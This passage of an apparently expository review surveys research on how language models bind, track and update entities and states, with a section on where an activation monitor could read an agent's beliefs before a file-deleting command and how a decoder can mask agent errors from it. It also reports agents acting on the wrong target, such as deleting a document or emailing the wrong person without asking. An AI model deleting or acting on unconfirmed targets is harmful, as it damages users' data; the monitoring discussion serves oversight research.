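Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences that push a model to store two bindings at one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the model has to link "food" to both Alice preparing and Bob consuming. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with a single word. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a model that stored only one binding at each object could reach 75%.

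Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent errors. Most models were nearly perfect when the same facts came in four separate sentences. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can carry its own binding. These results make it unlikely that the errors came from misunderstanding the words.

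Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both recent frontier models when the paper came out, mostly got the difficult sentences right. How they do it is unknown, but they may store both bindings at one token or put one of them on the next token. The test required an immediate answer. A model that can reason in writing will often split the sentence into simpler ones first, so an agent may get around the limitation without a better binding mechanism.

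### Comparison with an object file

Like object files, language models have an index that is separate from the content. In the letter experiment, the record stayed with its square even when the letter changed. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced one country with another in a language model, the model bound the new country to the same person.

A person's object file follows an object as it moves, so people can track identical crosses. A language model has only text, and it identifies an entity by its name and its position in the context. If a script renames report.csv, only the text that records the change links the old name to the new one.

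An object file also persists between uses. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found no lasting record of this kind in three models of about 3 billion parameters. A property was readable near the text that stated it, but less so further away, and the models retrieved it from that text again when a task required it. The drop in Bogdan and Lindsey's probe for earlier characters fits this finding. In the folder example, the activations at step 20 may contain very little about report.csv if the agent is busy with another file. Finding nothing about report.csv at that step therefore doesn't show that the agent has lost track of it.

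The model also cannot revise an earlier binding. If the apple moves from box F to box Q, the original binding at "apple" stays the same, and the correction has to be represented at later tokens. This does not determine whether the model combines the two into an updated state straight away or only when a question requires it. A person's object file can also retain an old property, but as part of the history of a single object.

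Models may be more flexible in one respect, because they can keep a past value apart from a present one, at least when the text labels them clearly. Steele and colleagues gave models texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." The models kept both colours and used a separate index to select between reality and the painting. A part of the activations that controlled this choice for one kind of context also controlled it for others, including beliefs, fiction and the past.

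These differences suggest that people and models will make different errors. A person who loses an object file may have nothing left to report, whereas a model that retrieves the wrong binding still has the right one in its context and will usually answer with a real property of a different entity.

### Do models make swap errors?

The second prediction is that many of an agent's errors should be swap errors, in which it confuses similar or adjacent entities. When *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested models with several competing variables, choosing the wrong candidate accounted for 65% to 100% of their errors, depending on the model and the distance. The bindings were often recoverable. At the longest distance, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the text repeated the correct binding at regular intervals.

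There is also evidence that models can confuse neighbouring entities. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the positional signal in the middle of a list, the model's stray answers clustered around the position they had patched in. This shows how the positional mechanism fails, but because the experiment altered the model's activations, it doesn't show how often neighbouring entities cause errors in normal use.

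Evidence on how similarity affects binding comes mainly from models that process images. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports more binding errors when the objects in an image share features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traces such errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to interference between overlapping representations. Such interference is also a leading explanation of the binding problem in human vision. These results are only indirect evidence about how agents handle similar file names, which are text rather than images.

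Research on human memory supports this part of the prediction better than Treisman's experiments on perception did. *Setting up for failure* (2025) describes extensive evidence that people swap items more often when the items are similar in the feature used as the cue, such as location. *A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits* (2026) presents a model of colour memory in which swaps are more common when there are more items and less common when the items are further apart. Most of the human evidence also suggests that people store the items correctly and select the wrong one at recall.

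In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They gave 16 models eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. When a model gave the wrong action, a linear probe at the last token found the right one in a median of 29% of cases, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight actions at random. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probe's answer generally changed to match, so the probe was not just detecting the most recent action.

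In some of these errors, therefore, the model failed to use a binding that its activations still contained. For most wrong answers, though, the probe did not find the right action either. In those cases, the model may never have formed the binding, or may have stored it somewhere other than the last token. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest was 97.9% accurate, so it made too few errors to study.

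In practical tasks, agents make errors that look like swaps. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes agents that always called the right tool but sometimes used it on the wrong thing. They rescheduled an internal meeting about a product launch when the user meant the launch itself, or emailed the wrong Alex. These actions can look normal in a log because the tool is correct and its target exists. The errors don't all have the same cause. In some tests, several old documents fitted the user's description equally well, and the agent deleted one of them. Even an agent that linked every document to its properties correctly could not have known which one the user meant, so it should have asked.

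## Whether the model updates a running state or works it out when asked

Binding lets a model answer questions about fixed facts, but a file's location can change as an agent works. Suppose the context records that the agent moved report.csv from the temporary folder to the archive at step 5, then to a backup folder at step 12. At step 25, the model could determine the file's current folder in either of two ways.

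The model could keep a running state, revising its record as it reads each event. By the end of step 12, its activations would encode the current folder of report.csv and of every other file. Or it could work out the answer on demand, in which case its activations would hold something more like a log, with separate traces of the two moves. The model would combine those traces only when a later token made the location of report.csv relevant.

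A probe can distinguish these two possibilities if it reads the activations before anything has singled out one file. If the model keeps a running state, probes at the end of step 12 should recover the location of every file. If it works out locations only when asked, those probes should fail, and a probe placed after a question should recover the answer to that question and little else.

The model might also apply the events one after another within a single token, as the vector passes up through the layers. A probe at the question would then find "archive" in earlier layers and "backup" in later ones.

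### Models trained on board games

The best-known evidence for an internal state comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

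The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra nonlinear layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, against about 26% on the untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited its activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board. The edit cut the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play.

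*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues largely settled this in 2023 by showing that linear probes could read the board if the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The first linear probes had failed because they used "black" and "white". According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), pushing the activations along one of these linear directions was enough to change the predicted moves.

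Othello is an unusually favourable place to look for a full state. Working out the legal moves takes information from all over the board, and training required a prediction after every move. A model that worked out the board only when needed would therefore have to do so after every move, and would give the same probe results as one that updated a running state. The Othello experiments show that a transformer can encode a complete state when its next token depends on one, but not that it will do so when the prediction doesn't require it.

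### Tracking shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how a model arrives at such a state. They trained small language models to read a sequence of instructions for rearranging three or five objects and output the resulting order after each instruction. Most experiments used a model with 160 million parameters and sequences of 100 rearrangements.

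Transformers are poorly suited to the obvious method, which is to apply the rearrangements one at a time. To compute the order after instruction 40, the model needs the order after instruction 39, which attention can only fetch from the layer below. Each instruction therefore requires another layer, so 100 instructions would take about 100 layers.

There is a shortcut, because rearrangements can be grouped. Combining the first with the second, and the third with the fourth, and then combining the two results gives the same order as applying all four in turn. A model that works this way doubles its reach at every layer:

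*h*(*t*, *l*) = combined effect of the last 2ˡ instructions, up to instruction *t*

Here *h*(*t*, *l*) is what the activations encode at instruction *t* after layer *l*. With grouping, seven layers reach back 128 instructions, more than enough for a sequence of 100. In such a sequence, a probe at layer 6 should find the correct order after each of the first 6 instructions but no later ones if the model works through them one at a time, and after each of the first 64 if it groups them.

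Li, Guo and Andreas found the rapid rise that grouping predicts, and their activation patching results also supported grouping. They found no evidence that models update the state one swap at a time. Some models learned a variant that first determines whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then uses grouping to choose among the rest. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned, so two models with the same design can need different probes.

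These models have a running state in their last layers, where the complete order of the objects can be read after each instruction. But they don't compute it by revising the previous state. In the middle layers, the activations at instruction 80 encode the combined effect of the last 8 or 16 instructions, which isn't enough to determine where any object is. A probe for object positions would find little in those layers, even if the model was about to give the right answer.

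The models were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on and much worse at longer lengths. The researchers leave open whether pretrained models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

### Limits on a single pass

Transformers need a shortcut to track state because they have a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Li, Guo and Andreas review results showing that a model with fixed depth can't track state over inputs of unlimited length, while one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length can. Tracking five objects as they are shuffled is among the hardest of these problems, in the sense that any of the others can be rewritten as a shuffling problem. Tracking three objects is easier, and a fixed number of layers is enough in principle.

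Depth requirements also add up when one part of a problem depends on another. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof by construction for problems that split into a chain of simpler ones, each using the running results of those before it. The network in the proof is a stack of blocks of layers, one block for each simpler problem.

Written reasoning relaxes the limit. Once a model has written down an intermediate state, the next tokens can start from that state and use all the layers again, so the model uses more tokens instead of more layers. If an agent writes "report.csv is now in the archive" after step 5, then after step 12 it only has to account for the one move made since.

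These limits apply to the hardest cases over long inputs. Following a single named file is often much easier, because the last command that moved it usually states its destination. If the model can find that command, it doesn't need to combine it with earlier ones.

### The box task

Pretrained models seem to take advantage of this. Tang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested the two hypotheses on a version of the box task in which the boxes' contents change. Each context first places objects in seven boxes, then gives up to twelve operations that put a new object in a box, remove one from a box, or move one between boxes. The context ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If Box 1 started with a peach, and the operations put in a watch and moved in an apple from Box 0, the model should name all three objects.

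The researchers read the activations at the final "the" and trained three sets of linear probes on them. Each set had one probe for each of the 100 objects in the dataset. The "global" probes predicted which box the object was in, if any. The "local" probes predicted only whether the object was in the box being asked about. The "mention" probes predicted whether the object appeared anywhere in the context.

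For objects that the context mentioned, the global probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy at every layer of CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The mention probes were also highly accurate, so the final token carried information about objects in other boxes, but that information was not organised by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, which is what the on-demand hypothesis predicts.

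The 0.9 overstates how well the local probes did, because most objects are not in any given box. These probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their positive answers were right. Similar probes at the box numbers within the operations, before the final sentence, found only 29%, and 13% of their positive answers were right. A box's contents were much more readable once the text reached the query about that box.

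Tang and colleagues also looked for signs that the model applies the operations one at a time within the final token. They trained probes for the box's earlier contents, as they stood before the last operation, the one before that, and so on. If the model applied the operations in order, the older contents should have been most readable in earlier layers. Instead, probes for old and final contents worked best at about the same layers, which suggests that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel.

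For "put", the model gathers information much as it retrieves a fixed binding. Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found similar evidence in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. They gave it a simpler box task and identified the attention heads that mattered most to its answer. From the last token, these heads attended strongly to the destination in the most recent command that moved the object.

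There are two reasons to be careful with the result for the global probes. First, the probes were linear, and the Othello experiments show that linear probes can miss a state if their labels don't match how the model encodes it. Second, the models were not very good at the task in the form used for probing. Llama-3.1-70B gave a box's exact contents in only 26% to 56% of cases, depending on the number of operations, although part of the shortfall came from empty boxes. When the prompt included two worked examples, it got 57% to 91% right. A model that tracks the boxes more reliably might have a full state even if these models don't.

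### A tag that removes an object everywhere

"Remove" is harder to study than "put" because the model has to leave something out. Tang and colleagues compared how highly the model ranked an object as its next word with and without a sentence saying the object had been removed. The sentence lowered the object's rank relative to the others, even when the removal was from a different box than the one in the question, though by less.

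Probes found a signal for removal at both the object's name and the box number in the "remove" sentence. When the researchers erased the signal at the object's name, in early layers, the model named the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number made no difference. So the model appears to tag a jar, for example, as "removed" rather than "removed from Box 2", and the tag suppresses the word "jar" whichever box the question is about. The activations at the box number do encode which box lost the object, less clearly as the operations accumulate, but the model doesn't use that information to leave the object out.

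The original dataset could not expose this flaw because every object in it exists in only one box, so removing an object everywhere always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote cases where this gives the wrong answer. Suppose Box 0 holds a pill, and Box 3 holds a jar and another pill. The text removes the pill from Box 0 and asks what is in Box 3. The right answer is the jar and the pill, since Box 3 hasn't changed. A model that has tagged "pill" as removed will answer only "jar".

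The researchers tested 300 examples of each of three situations. In the examples where the model wrongly left the object out, they erased the tag at a single layer to see whether the model would then include it. The repair figures are for the layer where this worked best.

| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
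| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't hold it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold objects with the same name, and one is removed | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it in a box again | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The repair worked in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag caused most of those errors. It worked less well when an object came back, probably because the model must also get the order of the two operations right, which erasing a tag doesn't help with. The larger model's 50% in that row is based on a handful of failures.

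The researchers predicted these errors from the mechanism before testing for them. The same mechanism could cause errors in a file system, where names often repeat. An agent that deletes config.json from a test folder might then act as though the config.json in the production folder were gone too. The researchers didn't test this, and full file paths may make the two copies easier to tell apart than two pills.

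### Why the results differ

The models with a readable full state were far smaller than the ones without it, so size can't be the main reason for the difference. Training is a more likely reason. Othello-GPT and the shuffling models learned from tasks that required a complete state after every event, whereas a pretrained model learns mostly from ordinary text, where the next word rarely depends on the location of everything mentioned so far.

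Tang and colleagues suspect that what matters most is whether each operation names the object it affects. The operations in their task do, so the model can find the relevant ones later by searching for the name or the box. An instruction to swap positions 2 and 3 doesn't name any object, so identifying which objects it moved requires knowing what was in those positions beforehand. The model can't look that up unless someone has written it down.

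If this is right, a pretrained model should show more of a running state when the text doesn't name what moves. Dai and Fan (2026) report evidence of this in newer models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They first had models count identical items, a task in which no single item records the total. In gpt-oss-20b, they replaced the activations for the last eight items with those from a sequence of a different length, then added more items. In 10 of 13 cases, the model's answer was exactly the other sequence's count plus the number of added items. The activations for the recent items therefore held a running total that the model used.

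They then applied the same method to gemma-4-26b, using a task in which instructions swap the contents of two locations. They paired histories that had different first swaps but the same second swap, and copied only the activations for the second swap from one history into the other. Copying these activations should change the model's answers only if they record more than the second swap. For objects whose locations differed between the two histories, the model gave the location from the other history in 28% to 59% of its answers, depending on the version of the task, compared with 13% to 39% in a control that copied the model's own activations back. When asked about the first swap, the model still reported it correctly every time. So the activations for the second swap carried some of the result of the first.

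This is only a partial running state. The copied activations did better than the control in every version of the task, but in one version the margin was only 45 answers to 37, out of 96. The experiment covers one model and histories of two swaps. But it rules out the strongest on-demand hypothesis, that pretrained models never combine events until a question arrives. A model may well keep a partial running state and work out the rest when asked, depending on what it can look up in the text.

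*Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture in chess, looking only at the model's outputs. GPT-4o received the moves of real games and had to write out the resulting board. Each board's score was the share of random four-move continuations from it that would also be legal on the true board. The average score fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50, but the model's chance of producing a legal next move stayed near one. Choosing a single move takes less information than listing every piece, so a model can keep acting sensibly after its account of the whole board has gone wrong.

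It is uncertain whether any of this applies to the largest current models. The 70-billion-parameter model made fewer removal errors than the 13-billion one in all three situations, but probes of both models suggested that neither keeps a global state. Better answers could come from more reliable retrieval as easily as from a running inventory.

Agents that reason at every step are a different case. When Dai and Fan turned on gemma-4-26b's written reasoning, the copied activations had almost no effect. The model restated the starting positions, applied the swaps in order, and placed the object correctly in 38 of 39 cases in which the edit had previously misled it. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning in steps also shortens the stretch of text over which the model has to rely on a fading signal. In an agent of this kind, the nearest thing to a running state may be its own written notes,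 which are just as easy to retrieve when they are wrong.

### Where and when to read

A monitor therefore can't rely on finding a full inventory of the agent's files at any one token. It has to read at a point where the model needs to work out the fact being checked. In a command to copy report.csv, the file's name prompts the model as a question would, so the tokens just after the name are a more promising place to read than the end of the previous tool result.

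Deleting the temporary folder is a harder case, because the command names the folder but none of the files in it. The local probes in the box task succeeded when the text included a question about a box's contents, and a delete command includes no such question. A model that works out the state only on demand could write the command without working out that report.csv is in the folder. Its activations would then encode neither "archive" nor "temporary folder" as the file's location, and a monitor would have no decoded location to compare with the command.

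Before the command to delete the temporary folder runs, the monitor could give a copy of the model the same context followed by "The temporary folder contains", then read the activations or the answer. This should make the copy retrieve the folder's contents from the context. But it shows what the model can work out when asked, which may be more than it had worked out when it issued the command.

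A decoder could also build an inventory by following events one at a time, but it may then be doing the tracking instead of the model. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover the location of every object after each sentence of simple stories in which people carry things between rooms. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations got 42% right. A decoder that followed each person and each object's holder through the story, and combined the two with a fixed rule, got 98.1%. The same decoder got 98.5% when Liu gave it only the word vectors that enter the model's first layer, before any processing by the model. For an agent, such a decoder could keep a good record of the environment state, but it could also hide the agent's errors from the monitor. If the agent had misread the result of a failed file move, the decoder might still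 output the file's correct location, and the monitor would conclude that the agent knew it.

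## How much a model can keep track of at once

If a model can look up each fact when it needs it, tracking many entities may be no harder than tracking a few. Human memory suggests instead that accuracy should fall as the number grows. Researchers have tested this on language models with sequences of letters, rows of identical symbols, shuffled cups and short stories. The results differ so much between tasks that no single number describes a model's capacity.

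### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back test, the last letter of "r, t, r" is a match, but the last letter of "r, k, t, r" is not, because the letter two places back is k. The first r is a lure, a nearby letter that matches the current one but is the wrong number of places back. People make most of their false alarms on lures.

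*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 pretrained models on the task, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved examples and a sequence of 24 letters. It also showed the correct answers for earlier letters, so a model never built on its own mistakes. Gong measured performance with *d′*, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches, in units of their spread. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. If matches and non-matches are equally common and the model favours neither answer, a *d′* of 1 means about 69% correct.

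The median *d′* fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong et al., 2023) had reported a similar decline. In the 2-back test, the typical model wrongly answered "match" to 79% of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

A weak model might fail because it has misunderstood the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) attributes at least part of the gap between weak and strong models to such misunderstanding. Gong therefore checked which rule, such as 1-back or 3-back, best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule differed from the instructed rule in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at N = 4 or above.

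The decline seems to fit a shared resource better than a fixed number of slots. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, scored 4.28, 2.42, 1.60 and 1.29 as N rose from 1 to 4, with no flat stretch before the fall. A person has to hold more letters in memory as N rises, but the model always has the whole sequence in its context, and only the position of the relevant letter changes. The test therefore measures how well a model picks out one item among competitors rather than how many items it can store.

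### Finding the letter and misreading it

There are two explanations for these errors. On the precision account, positions compete for attention, and a model that can't separate neighbouring ones sharply gives some of the target's weight to the letters beside it. On the interference account, the model attends to the correct position, but its activations mix the target with other recent letters, which corrupts the decision.

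*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) had already argued for the interference account. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues found that models encode several letters in overlapping form, and that suppressing information about the letters improved performance. But both accounts predict errors on neighbouring letters, so Gong examined what happened inside the models on the trials they got wrong.

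Gong used activation patching to find the attention heads that mattered most, then looked at matches the models missed. In the median model, these heads attended mainly to a neighbouring position on only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. On most of the other misses, either the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, or it pointed to the right one but later layers did not preserve it.

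On lures, the heads usually attended to the wrong position, as expected from a search for the current letter, since the lure is where that letter appears. To answer correctly, the model also has to use how far back the letter appeared. Gong trained a linear probe to tell matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. At N = 2, the median AUC was 1.00 for the probe and 0.63 for the models' own preference between the two answers. Of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches, the probe correctly classified 95% at N = 2 and 86% at N = 3.

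Qwen2.5-14B is an exception to these medians. Its heads attended to a neighbour on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the few that Gong examined may be poor evidence of how this one works. The attention evidence for interference is therefore weakest in the model most similar to those that run agents.

### Sharper attention or fewer distractors

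Gong's interventions are better evidence because different repairs should work under the two accounts. Sharpening attention should help if it is too blurred, but removing the content of other letters should help more if they interfere. Gong found the directions in the residual stream that encode which letter appeared, then removed half of that information for every earlier letter except the target.

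| Change to the model | Median change in *d′* |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the activations, equally large | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's identity instead | −1.54 |

Removing the other letters' identity helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In the median model at N = 2 and 3, it cut false alarms from 23% to 9% without reducing correct detections. The benefit grew with model size. Qwen2.5-14B's score at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, better than its unaided score at N = 2.

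A simple formula shows why this works better than sharpening. Suppose the researcher removes a fraction *α* of the distractors' content:

*d′*(*α*) = (*S* + (1 − *α*)*β*) / √((1 − *α*)²*σ*_D² + *σ*_z²)

*S* is the separation that the target provides. *β* is the bias from distractors, which is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. *σ*_D² is the variance that distractors add, and *σ*_z² is all other noise. With invented values of *S* = 2, *β* = −0.5 and both variances equal to 1, removing half the distractors' content raises *d′* from 1.06 to 1.57. Sharpening one head removes only that head's distractor content, which is little if the head already attends mostly to the target. The formula predicts that removing all distractor content should work best, but in practice removing half did better.

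The precision account holds for a very small transformer. With a single attention layer and no residual stream, a model can't compare two letters directly, and its performance falls as N rises. With a second layer, the model can copy the earlier letter to the current position in the first layer and compare the two letters in the second. Gong trained two-layer models on N-back alone. Those with learned position codes, vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence, scored above 6 at every N from 1 to 6, while those without position codes scored below 2. The decline in pretrained models therefore comes from how they learned to use their layers, and the transformer design doesn't make it inevitable.

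A monitor may be able to catch errors on lures, because a probe can often recover the information the model failed to use. However, the evidence comes from one artificial task. Gong's repair also requires knowing which letter is the target, so it can't work as a general fix.

### Old values of the same thing

N-back errors come from letters at different positions, but an agent also has to handle several values of one fact, such as the successive folders a file has been in. Wang and Sun (2025) tested this in *Unable to Forget* with a stream of updates in which later values replace earlier ones and the model has to give the latest. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), their main finding was that models systematically answer with overwritten values. The prediction about replaced values requires this kind of error.

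Models' memory only partly resembles human memory. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that in every one, old information disrupted new information more than new disrupted old. Experiments where people learn pairs of items usually find the reverse. The models almost never invented a value, and when old information interfered, they tended to return an early value. Xiong and colleagues, however, found a bias towards recent items in N-back, so which items intrude seems to depend on the task.

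### Counting identical items

A model can search for letters and values by name. Dai and Fan removed that help by asking models to count a row of identical symbols, such as "a, a, a, a".

They asked each model for the exact count at increasing lengths and marked each reply right or wrong. A model's counting capacity is the length that best divides this record into a part where it is mostly right and a part where it is mostly wrong. For a cut after the first *k* of *n* lengths, the fit is

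*ℓ*(*k*) = *c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂)

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the numbers of right answers before and after the cut, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the corresponding accuracies. Among the cuts where *p*₁ is above one half and *p*₂ is below it, the capacity is the one with the highest *ℓ*. Defining capacity by the first wrong answer would have been misleading, because in 284 of 296 measurements the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first mistake.

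The study tested 205 models, many of them with written reasoning both on and off. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4. Between models released in 2023 and those released in 2026, the median rose 1.6-fold while context windows grew about 80-fold. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 158, down from 622 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Accuracy collapsed abruptly, typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a range about one tenth as long as the model's capacity. If a model had a small, independent chance of miscounting each item, the same fall would be spread over a range about twice as long as the capacity. Many wrong answers were off by a round number. Beyond its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, and the last digit of its answer was usually right.

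A count is a single number, however many items contribute to it, so 50 is not the model's equivalent of the human limit of about four objects. The figure also depends on the symbols. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), which a fixed number of slots would not explain. Still, models ranked in roughly the same order across different symbols. In a comparison of 16 models and 11 formats, the model accounted for about three quarters of the variation, measured on a logarithmic scale.

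Dai and Fan tested 77 models both with and without written reasoning. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They suggest that reasoning doesn't help because a note such as "40 so far" can't be attached to any particular item. In 434 of 697 wrong answers, the final number didn't follow from the reasoning the model had written. This mismatch also occurred in right answers. One model gave up its tally at 93 and then correctly answered 198.

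The same models handled far more items when the items were distinct. Claude Sonnet 5 followed chains of about 300 links in which each word pointed to another, and found the right entry in tables of 1,000 word-number pairs every time. This supports the prediction that entities without distinguishing features are the hardest to track. It is also strong evidence against a limit of a few items when a simple lookup is enough.

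### The count inside the model

Dai and Fan also looked for the count in the activations of six open-weight models. Within a model's capacity, a linear probe in an early layer gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the last layer, accuracy had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points.

Beyond the capacity, the early reading kept rising with the true count, though more slowly, while the last-layer reading fell. As in the N-back result, early or middle layers contain information that the answer doesn't reflect, but the signal here is weaker. No probe could read the exact count beyond the boundary, so a monitor could tell that the count was large but not its exact value. Changing the count along the probe's direction at the final token left the answer unchanged, so the model wasn't using that part of the activations to answer.

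### Adding a second task

To test whether a second task lowers capacity, Dai and Fan placed one before the row of symbols and asked for both answers. They used two controls to separate the effect of tracking from that of extra text: a grid of digits with its answer already printed, and a passage with a reading question.

Each condition ran five times in two models. The controls left counting capacity at 90% to 103% of its normal value. Following a chain of pointers cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity to 67%, with nearly identical results in all five runs. Applying a rule to a grid cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity to 81%, but the grid control had already cut it to 91%, and the difference between the two could be chance. Applying a rule to a single row had seemed to cause large losses in one earlier run, but the effect disappeared on repetition.

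The prediction has therefore clearly held only once, in one model with one kind of second task. That result doesn't show that the tasks use a shared store, since they could interfere in some other way.

### Counting and long tasks

Dai and Fan compared counting capacity with the task horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Because better models tend to do well on everything, Dai and Fan controlled for general capability using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The partial correlation between counting capacity and task horizon was still 0.74 across 24 models.

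The correlation came from a screen of 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance result more likely, but it remained statistically significant after a correction for that. The evidence that counting helps predict the horizon is weaker. Adding it to the capability index improved predictions for developers left out of the fit, but the uncertainty range for the gain included zero. Claude Opus models are a partial counterexample, because their horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes over four releases while their counting capacity stayed near 600.

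Dai and Fan present the link as a hypothesis and say they have not shown good counting to be necessary or sufficient for long tasks. They also note that agents can write notes, so it is unclear why a limit on what a model can do without them should affect how long it can work.

### The shell game

The closest test to Pylyshyn and Storm's crosses uses videos of the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles them. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) made 100 synthetic videos of this game and a similar one with cards. Each video had three objects and five swaps. No single frame revealed where the target was, so a model had to follow its movement.

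All the existing models Liu and Lee tested scored near 33%, the rate for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro got 34%. It had scored 80% on the shell-game clips in an older benchmark, but some of those clips showed transparent or distinctive cups, and others had no swaps. When Liu and Lee kept only clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, its score fell to 31%.

The models failed even with two objects, so having too many to track can't be the explanation. Most answered almost perfectly when nothing moved but did much worse after a single swap. Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects is as hard as following long shuffles, which a model of fixed depth probably can't do. If the objects look different, the model can find the target again in the last frame. The proof doesn't cover two cups, where the model only needs to know whether the number of swaps is odd or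 even.

The models' written reasoning points to a problem with perception. Gemini 3 Pro listed swaps in a logical order and updated the ball's position after each, but some of the swaps had never happened. Liu and Lee then trained Molmo2, which was already trained to track objects in video, to write the target's coordinates for each half second of the video before answering. Its accuracy rose from near chance to 91%. Its remaining errors came from sudden jumps in the coordinates when it confused one cup with another. Pylyshyn and Storm expected the same kind of error from a method that updates a table of locations.

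### Tracking objects in stories

Language models can keep track of named objects better than people can. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, compared models with 48 people on short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The reader has to know where the key or the photo ended up.

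The simplest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest that people read had three objects and three places. From the simplest to the hardest, people's accuracy fell from 87% to 65% when they had to name the location, and from 89% to 76% when they chose between two continuations. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Some of these errors must come from inattention, since people missed 13% of the naming questions even in the simplest stories.

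Pythia-410M, with only 410 million parameters, matched humans at choosing between continuations. Two models of about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect at every level, including stories with four objects and four places. Replacing the objects with made-up words or absurd ones, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go in which containers.

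The conditions favoured the models. People had 40 seconds to read a story and then 15 seconds to answer a question about it, while the models had the whole text in their context when they answered.

### Names make the difference

Model strength doesn't fully explain the differences between these results, because the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B was almost perfect on the stories but could count only 27 identical symbols. Pythia-410M matched people on the stories but gave false alarms to 76% of neighbouring lures in Gong's 2-back test.

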